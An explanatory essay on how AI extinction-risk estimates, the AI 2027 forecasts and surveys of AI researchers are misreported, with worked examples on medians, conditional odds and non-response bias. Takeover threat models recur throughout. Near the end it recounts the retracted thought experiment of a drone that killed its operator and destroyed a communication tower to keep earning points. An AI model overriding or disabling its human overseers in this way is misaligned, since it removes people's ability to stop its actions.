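| Survey | What people estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
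| Bensinger, 2021, first question | a drastically worse future, from too little safety research | 44 | 20% | about 30% |
| Bensinger, 2021, second question | a drastically worse future, from AI not doing what its deployers intended | 44 | 30% | about 40% |
| The other survey | an existential catastrophe due to AI, ever | 75 | 10% | 23% |
| The other survey | the same, within 50 years | 75 | 5% | 12% |
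| Summit, 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34% |

The answers at the summit ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The popular picture roughly fits the nine people (15%) who gave 70% or more.

The summit question doesn't mention AI. Most respondents presumably had AI in mind, but one wrote that most of their probability came from the wider effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. The same person found permanent disempowerment hard to define, and wondered how much most people control their time even today. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

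### Who answered

People who think the risk from AI is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, so a survey of safety researchers will make experts in general look more worried than they are. The summit's organisers warned readers about this bias.

One critic complained that the organisers had invited people from a single cluster of opinion, the effective altruists around a few offices in Berkeley and Oxford. The critic guessed that this cluster accounts for about 30% of the thinking on the subject. The critic added that attendees had received memos by some of the cluster's most prominent members and might have repeated in the survey what they had just read. An organiser largely accepted the first point, but replied to the second that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos got the most attention, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading any.

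Another commenter listed groups that a summit like this might miss: MIRI, the campaigners of PauseAI, academic machine-learning researchers, Anthropic, and people who study how AI systems and institutions interact. An attendee thought about half of them were decently represented. Even if the criticism is right, it doesn't show which way the result is biased, because more people from MIRI and PauseAI would probably have raised the median and more academics would probably have lowered it.

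The median of 25% therefore describes only the answers of 59 people at one event. The spread is more informative because even people chosen partly for their similar views gave answers from 5% to 95%. No single figure represents what AI safety researchers believe.

### What a figure refers to

Paul Christiano thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will take over without killing everyone, so his probability of a really bad outcome depends on whether that means AI takeover or human extinction.

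The difference can be large even for one person. In 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. For what would follow, he mostly accepts the estimates of Ryan Greenblatt, who gives a 25% chance that a takeover would cause the death of literally every human. The chance of extinction by this route is then

0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875,

or about 9%. The 25% is conditional on a takeover, and the multiplication removes the condition. To get a total probability of extinction, one would have to add the routes that don't involve a takeover. There is also a catch about dates. Greenblatt counts deaths up to 300 years after the takeover, so the 9% is the chance that a takeover in the next ten years eventually leads to extinction, and the chance of extinction within those ten years is lower.

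A newspaper could accurately print either 35% or 9% as Shlegeris's view, provided it said what the number was for. If it compared his 35% with another researcher's 10% for extinction, readers would think the two disagreed sharply when their views might be nearly the same.

Low figures can be just as hard to interpret. Someone who understood Joshua Achiam of OpenAI to put the chance of misaligned AI killing everyone by 2032 at around one in a million asked him whether he thought that AI as good as top human experts won't exist by then, that it will exist but couldn't take over, or that it could take over but wouldn't kill everyone. The first belief would give no reason to think the risk by 2050 is low. By contrast, one of Bensinger's respondents answered about 2% to both questions while giving a 94% chance that people will build AGI, so doubt that AGI will be built explains little of this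 person's optimism.

The best-known conditional claim is the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When the host of the Clearer Thinking podcast asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill everyone if people built it, Soares began his answer with the same "if". Someone can fully accept the title and still think humanity will probably survive. If they see a 60% chance that governments will stop anyone from building such a machine, their probability of extinction from it is 40%.

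Reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares "say everyone will die" leave out the condition in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superhuman AI, and they hope to keep it from being built by persuading governments to halt the work. But critics who call them near-certain are right about the conditional claim, which the title states without a "might".

### Public figures

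Newspapers usually illustrate the range of opinion with its two extremes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, opens with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and LeCun at effectively zero. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* puts Yampolskiy at 99.99%. The first figure leaves humanity one chance in a hundred, and the second leaves it one in ten thousand. In the Axios article, LeCun calls any such number a wild guess and, instead of giving one, says the danger is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

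Most of the other well-known estimates fall much closer to the survey medians. Axios reports estimates of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the deep-learning pioneer, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Musk and Amodei run companies that build AI, so their estimates are poor evidence of what safety researchers think. Amodei's range is for a "catastrophic outcome", which needn't be extinction.

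Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. Most retellings of his own figure could easily include this caveat. The guesswork also explains why the numbers vary so much between questions. When a reader asked the people behind the scenario *AI 2027* how their P(doom) had changed, one of them answered that they didn't track it closely, and that bad news about governance and good news about the technical work roughly cancelled out.

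These estimates became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reported that the post received over 150 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and co-wrote the 2019 paper on inner misalignment, replied in agreement. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade".

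The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date. Coxon gave no probability, and Hubinger's date was later. The article attributes each statement correctly, so a careful reader can spot the mistake, but the page's summary for search engines and social media repeats it.

If Hubinger's figure had been exactly 10% over ten years, and the danger were the same every year, the chance of surviving the 4.3 years to the end of 2030 would be 0.9^0.43, or about 0.956. The risk over that period would therefore be about 4%. It would be lower if most of the danger comes later, which seems to be Hubinger's view. GDN Online reported that he called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about what they might develop into.

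More established outlets also blurred the dates. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened with three Anthropic researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which is accurate for Coxon but not for Hubinger. On the same day, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave Hubinger's time span correctly, but it introduced the subject with a list of odds for "AI catastrophe", from 10% up to "sometimes far higher", as if they were all estimates of the same thing.

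Coxon claimed that senior people tone down their views for the press and express more fear in private. If so, anonymous answers should be more pessimistic than signed ones. Bensinger's anonymous survey fits this, because its probabilities of catastrophe were higher than most of the roughly 15 estimates people had already published. One commenter on the survey also remembered giving lower probabilities than usual to people who might find high ones off-putting. But three other anonymous surveys, including the one with 75 respondents, had lower results than Bensinger's. At least as of 2021, then, the evidence that researchers hid their real fears was weak.

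### The year in "AI 2027"

The most familiar date for catastrophe comes from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI agents learn to do AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. The story then splits into two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone in mid-2030. Many people remember this as a prediction that the world would end in 2027.

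The AI 2027 scenario has no catastrophe in 2027, and its team didn't think even the breakthroughs it describes were more likely than not to happen that year. Scott Alexander, a co-author, announced it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Alexander asked whether the team really expected things to move so fast and answered "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and others on the team had medians between the later 2020s and the early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one-in-five chance that events would go at least that quickly.

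AI 2027 kept its date for AGI because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". A mode can be well before a median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 16% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 7% in 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but it has an 84% chance of being wrong, and the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. AI forecasts tend to have this shape because a war or strict regulation could delay AGI by decades, but it can't arrive earlier than the present.

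In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2195. Eli Lifland, another co-author, gave the same odds for 2028 and 2165.

Their median forecasts for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, have changed as follows. The entries before 2025 are rougher because they come from older statements that defined AGI in varying ways.

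| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's earliest recorded forecast, from 2018, implies a median of around 2070. Over the whole period, both forecasters have moved their dates much closer, with a partial reversal in 2025.

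Kokotajlo's dates are earlier than those of most people at the 2026 summit, whose median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Half of them gave a year between 2031 and 2036. They used yet another definition of AGI, an AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Several said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had left out physical work. All of these dates are for the arrival of powerful AI, not for a disaster.

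### How the press reported the revisions

The New York Times interviewed Kokotajlo in May 2025 under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The headline left out the "may" that the interviewer, Ross Douthat, used in his introduction, where he said that "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027.

The larger errors came in January 2026, after the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model. A Guardian story, which the Irish Examiner carried as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, compared 2027 with new forecasts of the early 2030s for AI that codes autonomously and 2034 for superintelligence. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that several newspapers had compared the most likely year in an old forecast with a new result based on medians, which makes the revision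 look larger than it was. The newspapers had also attributed the default dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although they came from Lifland's settings.

Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. A reader who saw 2027 and 2034 in the same story would probably have thought it had moved by seven years.

Parts of the Guardian story were careful. It mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, and it quoted Kokotajlo as saying "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". That quote corrects the comparison in the rest of the article, but a reader has to stop and think to notice.

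Inc. magazine went much further. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opens by saying that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". This turns one of the scenario's two endings into a prediction and moves the deaths three years earlier. The article then says the scenario's authors went back on a forecast they had never made. TechCentral.ie made a smaller error in the other direction, writing that humanity would die by "the mid-2030s" instead of in mid-2030.

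The forecasters wrote to all the publications they had criticised. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong.

*AI 2027* is partly to blame, because its title names a year that most of its writers thought too early. It also came with five research appendices, which made it look more like a forecast than an illustration. The AI Futures Project admits that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently, so a reporter would have had trouble making the right comparison. One member of the team has defended using the most likely year, as long as the team was open about it, but has also said it would have been reasonable to push for dates between Kokotajlo's and everyone else's. Lifland gave a similar account in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying that almost everyone on the team saw 2027 as at least close to the most likely year.

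The story that forecasters keep postponing their predictions also went out of date quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Both forecasts moved earlier mainly because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than they had expected.

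That summer the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and estimated that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Other parts of the scenario have been less accurate. In the scenario, China had merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but as far as the forecasters could tell, this had not happened.

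The summer forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, a condition that a headline could easily omit. The same group is campaigning for governments to slow it down. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its July proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The date in the proposal's title, *AI 2040*, is the group's goal. The group expects superintelligence well before then if nobody acts, but anyone who sees the title next to *AI 2027* could mistake it for another postponed forecast.

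## How surveys of AI researchers have been misreported

Two popular slogans about AI researchers are that half of them see at least a 10% chance that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that only 3% of them worry about existential risk. Both figures come from real surveys of the whole field, most of whose members, unlike the people at the 2026 summit, don't work on safety. The slogans seem to contradict each other because both leave out part of the question that the researchers answered. With the full wording, the two results are quite consistent.

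### Where "half of AI researchers" came from

In the summer of 2022 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some incomplete. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the exact wording of the questions.

One question went to everyone surveyed. It asked them to assume that machines would some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 559 people who answered gave the worst outcome a median probability of 5%.

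*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) explains that AI Impacts added two more explicit questions because "extremely bad" might include disasters well short of extinction. Each question went to a random part of the sample. One asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of its 149 answers was 5%. The other asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome. The median of its 162 answers was 10%, and half of the respondents (81) gave 10% or more.

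The slogan is about those 81 people. Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, traces its spread from a popular talk by the technology critic Tristan Harris. According to Harris's website, half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they fail to control AI. The physicist Max Tegmark repeated the claim in Time without mentioning control. In the New York Times, the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote of "over 700 top academics", roughly the number who answered any part of the survey.

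All these versions describe the people who answered as "AI researchers" or "academics" in general. AI Impacts had contacted only authors at two conferences, and five in six didn't reply. The versions from Harris and Tegmark also leave out "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a reader will assume that everyone had literal extinction in mind. AI Impacts doesn't know how much of the probability was for extinction, and has said there is some evidence that the share is low.

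Tegmark's version also leaves out the part about control, and therefore describes the broader question. The median answer to that question was 5%, so fewer than half of its respondents can have given 10% or more.

An accurate sentence would be less catchy but still striking: "Of 162 machine-learning authors who answered, half saw at least a 10% chance that people's failure to control AI will cause extinction or something comparably permanent."

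### The charge about small numbers

Sundin's main objection was that 162 answers from 4,271 invitations is a response rate of 4%, far too low for sweeping conclusions. This is the wrong denominator, because most of the other 4,109 people never saw the question and so didn't decline to answer it. Either they didn't take the survey, or AI Impacts had given them different questions to keep it short.

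Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in 2025. The survey assigned questions at random, so the people who got any given question are an unbiased sample of all participants. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it.

However, those percentages are from the 2023 survey. The FAQ describes the other years as "very similar", but this is only partly true of 2022, the survey the slogan is based on.

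AI Impacts did assign questions at random in 2022, except that people who had taken part in earlier surveys got their old questions again. Those had also been assigned at random, so the exception probably matters little. Far more people gave up, though, and only 536 of the 738 participants (73%) finished. Grace also says that practically everyone answered some version of the extinction question. That was true in 2023, but in 2022 only 311 participants (42%) did.

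One can work out how much harm the dropouts could have done. Suppose that every one of the 27% who left early would have answered below 10% on the question about control. The share who gave 10% or more would then be

0.726 × 0.5 = 0.363,

or about 36% instead of half. If all of them would have given 10% or more, it would be 64%. Neither extreme is at all likely, but the 2022 data alone can't exclude a figure some way from half. With 162 answers, luck in who got the question adds a margin of about eight percentage points either way.

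In 2023, AI Impacts put the same question to a larger group. Hardly anybody dropped out, and 51% of 661 people gave a probability of 10% or more. Sundin wrote before those results existed and had reason to want more data than 162 answers, but the larger sample supported the earlier result.

Sundin also accused Harris and others of choosing the scarier of two similar questions, with a median twice as high. They did choose it, but the doubling overstates the difference in responses. People tend to answer in round numbers, so when nearly half give 10% or more, a few more worried answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more on the broader question, where the median was 5%, compared with 51% on the question about control, where the median was 10%.

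It is still odd that the narrower question got the higher answers, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could end humanity. Grace called the result "weirdly more" at the time. Different people answered the two questions, so the difference may be chance. AI Impacts also suggests a common error of judgement, in which people find a specific story more likely than a general category that includes it.

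The complaint that the slogan ignores respondents' optimism is harder to answer. In the question with five outcomes, 50 people gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 50%, while 110 gave the extremely good one at least 50%, so the same data could also support an optimistic slogan.

### What the 2023 survey found

For the next survey, in October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to authors from six publication venues instead of two and got 2,778 responses. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published the results beside those for 2022. They asked about extreme outcomes in four ways:

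| What people estimated | Answers in 2022 | Median in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2023 | Gave 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming machines come to outdo people at every task | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| extinction or similar disempowerment from people's inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
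| extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The share who saw at least a 10% chance was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, so "half" is the top of the range. On the question with five outcomes, the share had been 48% a year earlier, and the average probability of the worst outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The researchers' answers became slightly less extreme in both directions, even though ChatGPT made AI risk front-page news that year.

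Respondents to the question behind the 38% figure had to assume that machines will outdo people at every task, a condition that retellings usually omit. A researcher who doubts that anyone will ever build such machines could give a high answer and still think the overall danger is small. The three explicit questions about extinction have no such condition.

Grace and colleagues themselves misstate the result once, describing the 41% to 51% as people who gave a chance "greater than" 10%. Elsewhere they write "at least" 10%, which must be correct, because if 51% had answered above 10% on the question about control, the median would have been above 10% too.

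### "Median 5%" is not "5% of researchers"

Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, warned readers about a different mistake, confusing the median estimate with the share of researchers who expect an extremely bad outcome. A median of 5% means that the researcher in the middle of the range of opinion sees a 5% chance of such an outcome.

If seven researchers put the probability of disaster at 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5%. Four of the seven gave 5% or more, three gave 10% or more, and one thinks disaster more likely than not. A newspaper that reported that 5% of these researchers were worried would be confusing the median probability with the share of researchers who are worried.

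In the 2022 data, a quarter of respondents gave the worst outcome no chance, 48% gave it at least 10%, and 9% gave it at least 50%, up from 3% in 2016. The median shows none of this, which is a good reason to report the spread with it.

Press reports of the 2023 survey mostly changed the thresholds. Semafor reported that nearly 58% of the researchers "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences", but 58% is the share who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. Somebody who answered 1% would presumably also agree that AI *could* cause a catastrophe, so the share who agree must be higher than 58%. Grace and colleagues also found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of these optimists still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad one. Gizmodo changed "at least 5%" to "non-zero", which suggests that the other 52% of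 the optimists saw no danger, when many of them may have answered 1% or 2%.

Sceptical headlines can overstate too. In January 2024, Scientific American ran an article headlined *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which states as fact what the article itself treats as a suspicion. The subheading says only that the survey "may have been biased", and the text reports several researchers' worries and Grace's replies. Nothing in the article shows that a fairer survey would have found less concern.

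### The people who don't answer

The researchers' suspicion is worth examining, because only 15% of the people AI Impacts could reach took part in its 2023 survey. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't, a problem called non-response bias.

Suppose 300 out of 1,000 researchers are worried about extinction, and 30% of the worried researchers fill in the survey but only 15% of the others do. That makes 90 worried respondents and 105 unworried ones, so 46% of respondents are worried, compared with 30% of all the researchers. Inviting 100,000 people instead of 1,000 would not help, because the two groups would still respond at different rates.

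To guard against this, AI Impacts wrote to people individually, offered them $50, sent reminders, and described the survey's subject only as "the future of AI progress". But some people looked at the questions before deciding whether to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, told Scientific American that he had read the questions and declined because many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and later regretted it. He objected that the survey invites speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

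The 2023 survey gives a rough idea of how many people did the same as Dietterich. Of the 3,270 people who opened it, 492 left without answering anything. If all 492 would have given less than 10% on the broader extinction question, the share who gave 10% or more would fall from 47% to about 40%. That is a real difference, but the concern would still be widespread.

People who deleted the email are more of a problem, because nobody knows what they think. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the rest, as in the example above, a result of 47% would mean that about 31% of those invited were worried. There is some evidence against a bias that large. Only 10% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people, so committed safety researchers can't have made up much of the sample. Among respondents who had thought about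 the subject little or very little, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for more work. She guessed that the people who answer such requests are more junior. She was right, as invitees with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as invitees in general. But seniority made little difference to the answers. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents.

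Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out AI ethics conferences. More responses from the same six venues could not fix that omission, so in any summary of the results, "AI researchers" can only mean researchers from those venues.

Critics have also pointed out that AI Impacts gets money from funders connected with effective altruism, some of which have supported campaigns about existential risk. This funding is a fair reason to read the survey questions closely, but it doesn't show how people would have answered different questions. The FAQ reasonably points out that much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents, to reduce the bias that critics suspect.

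### How wording changes the answers

Framing effects are a more serious weakness than non-response, and some of those in AI Impacts' own results are large. In 2023 it asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why, although what came before each question also differed.

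Respondents' forecasts depended on whether AI Impacts asked them for a year or a probability. When asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task, their answers put it 17 years away. When AI Impacts named the years and asked for the probabilities, their answers put the 50% chance 34 years away.

The most extreme case comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. In a 2023 report, it described asking college graduates how likely humanity was to die out by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing some examples of unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million. The percentage is larger by a factor of

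0.05 ÷ (1/15,000,000) = 750,000.

The gap was similarly enormous for extinction caused by AI. One example was a person's 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

This test changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. The lightning example may have lowered people's estimates by suggesting that the question was about numbers that small. A percentage box may raise estimates, since hardly anyone thinks to type 0.0001. Neither format is neutral, so it would be a mistake to treat the tiny answer as what people really believe.

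If AI researchers behave in the same way, their 5% might stand for something much smaller. Grace gives several reasons to doubt it. Someone whose real guess is one in a million, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. Nearly half of the respondents gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that they too meant almost nothing. As far as she knows, the effect has also turned up only once. And researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had presumably met some other small probabilities along the way, gave higher answers than the rest, with a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment. (That last point is weaker than it looks, because people may think a lot about AI risk *because* it worries them.)

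Her arguments make it unlikely that the researchers' answers are wrong by a factor of 750,000. They don't make 5% a measurement. Other surveys, with other wordings and other people, have produced different figures:

- In 2019, machine-learning authors gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median of 2%.
- In a 2022 forecasting exercise, the median chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction.
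- In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

Dietterich doubts that many of the people who fill in these surveys are "performing a careful risk analysis", and he is surely right. Grace largely agrees and calls the answers rough estimates. The answers are mainly useful for testing the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously, and for that it hardly matters whether the typical answer is 2% or 10%.

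### Where "only 3%" came from

The opposite slogan comes from a group at University College London who disliked the AI Impacts survey. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as fortune-tellers, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The criticism about uncertainty is somewhat unfair, because the survey published the whole spread of answers, from 0% upwards. But respondents who thought extinction was the wrong subject could not say so in a box for a percentage.

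In June and July 2024, researchers asked people who had published AI papers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers, or about 126.

The slogan "only 3% of AI researchers worry about existential risk" leaves out the word "most". The question asked what researchers worry about most, and people can worry about a risk without ranking it first. Most people who insure their house against fire would name something else as their greatest worry, perhaps money or their children.

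No worry was common by this measure. Malicious use, the most common, came up in 10.6% of the answers, misinformation in 8.8%, jobs in 7.1%, bias in 4.5% and damage to the environment in 1.3%. Existential risk ranked sixteenth of about 50 worries. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 how much concern the spread of false information deserved, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme", yet the reasoning behind the slogan would imply that more than nine in ten AI researchers don't worry about misinformation.

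The category's boundary also matters. A separate category for alignment and control (4.0%) includes the worry about "making increasingly high-stakes decisions" with AI that may not share people's interests. Three smaller categories contain related fears: advanced AI (2.0%), safety in general (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Since one answer could fall into several categories, the share that mentioned at least one of these five subjects must be between 4% and 12%. Even the 12% should not be quoted as the true level of existential concern, because not everyone who worries about control is thinking of extinction. A fair comparison would also merge the categories for bad or careless use, which together cover nearly a quarter of the answers.

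The paper mostly words the finding correctly, as the share of researchers who are "most worried" about existential risk. The distortion appears in the team's popular account, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which came out a month after Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Karanam, who had sorted most of the survey responses and knew their limits, answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". The article later adds that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", and that a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI. Readers who get that far will have roughly the right idea, but many more people will see the headline.

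### Three response rates from one survey

O'Donovan and colleagues sent 99,516 invitations. What share of people responded depends on what counts as a response:

| What counts as a response | People | Share of invitations |
|---|---|---|
| starting the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| completing it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| completing it and being part of the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

The London team left out completed surveys from people who hadn't clicked "yes" on the consent form. Its paper gives the response rate as 7.6%. AI Impacts gives it as 4%, and compares this with its own 15%. Both numbers are correct, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question, while the 4% includes only people whose responses were in the final analysis. Completed surveys as a share of all the addresses on each list come to 13% for AI Impacts and 5% for the London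 survey. AI Impacts' rate is still more than twice as high, perhaps because it paid people and the London team didn't.

The 3,718 people who answered the question about worries were 3.7% of those invited. By Sundin's way of counting, that is the same "4 percent" that was cited to discredit the 2022 extinction question. Unlike the 2022 question, the London team's question was put to everyone invited, so the low figure does mean that nearly all of them did not answer. Anyone who rejects the "half" because so few people answered has a stronger reason to reject the "3%".

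I wouldn't reject either.

A low response rate can bias a survey but doesn't prove that it is biased. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. They don't report a comparison of respondents with non-respondents, so nobody can tell which way any bias would push their result.

### What the two surveys support together

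The same researcher could fit both survey results. Someone who sees a 10% chance that AI will someday end human control, and is certain that it is spreading false news now, would count towards the "half" in one survey and could easily answer "misinformation" in the other.

In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts found the same gap between taking a danger seriously and giving it priority. It showed researchers Russell's argument that a machine gives you what you ask for, not what you want. Of those who answered, 58% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 27% thought it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

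General optimism is also consistent with both findings. In the London survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. A researcher can believe that and still see a 5% chance of catastrophe. Similarly, most of AI Impacts' respondents expected a good outcome, and many of them still saw a real chance of a terrible one. In 2023, 55% of those asked also said that people's concerns about future risks from AI are due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, which neither slogan reflects.

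A large minority of the researchers who publish at the main conferences, and perhaps half, saw at least a one-in-ten chance of extinction or something close to it, while few researchers in the wider field named it as their greatest worry. It would be wrong to conclude that half of them expect extinction, or that 97% see no danger. The surveys also can't show how large the danger is, because the respondents are experts in building AI, not in forecasting.

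Both sets of answers are getting old. AI Impacts' latest published figures are from October 2023 and the London team's are from July 2024, and AI has changed a great deal since. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. In June 2026 the FAQ still listed them as "coming soon".

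## How thought experiments and staged tests are reported as real events

A story about an AI turning on people may describe something imagined, something staged by researchers, or something that happened to people outside any experiment. Retellings of three of the best-known recent stories made the AI's behaviour seem closer to real life than it was. Some critics make the opposite mistake and treat a result as worthless because researchers staged the test.

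### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone whose job was to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. In his account, a human operator had the final say on each strike, but the drone earned points for destroying sites, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. After its trainers deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop its strikes.

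The society's summary quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation", and reporters believed him. On 1 June Vice reported that an AI drone had gone rogue and killed its operator in a simulated test. Vice soon put quotation marks around "Kills" in its headline and added details to make clear that nobody had died. Channel 4 found similar headlines at Insider and Fox News.

Shortly before 1 a.m. the next day, Vice changed the story because the Air Force denied having run any such simulation. By 7:30 Vice had changed it again, because Hamilton had told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it and wouldn't need to "in order to realise that this is a plausible outcome".

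Vice made its first and last amendments less than eleven hours apart, but the story had already spread. *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) describes an Instagram video that claimed, on the day of the retraction, that a drone in training "had a mind of its own".

Some doubts remain. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* points out that a spokesperson at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base in Florida. That was a fair reason to doubt the first denial, but a much weaker one after Hamilton withdrew the claim. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) had no details of the thought experiment or who came up with it.

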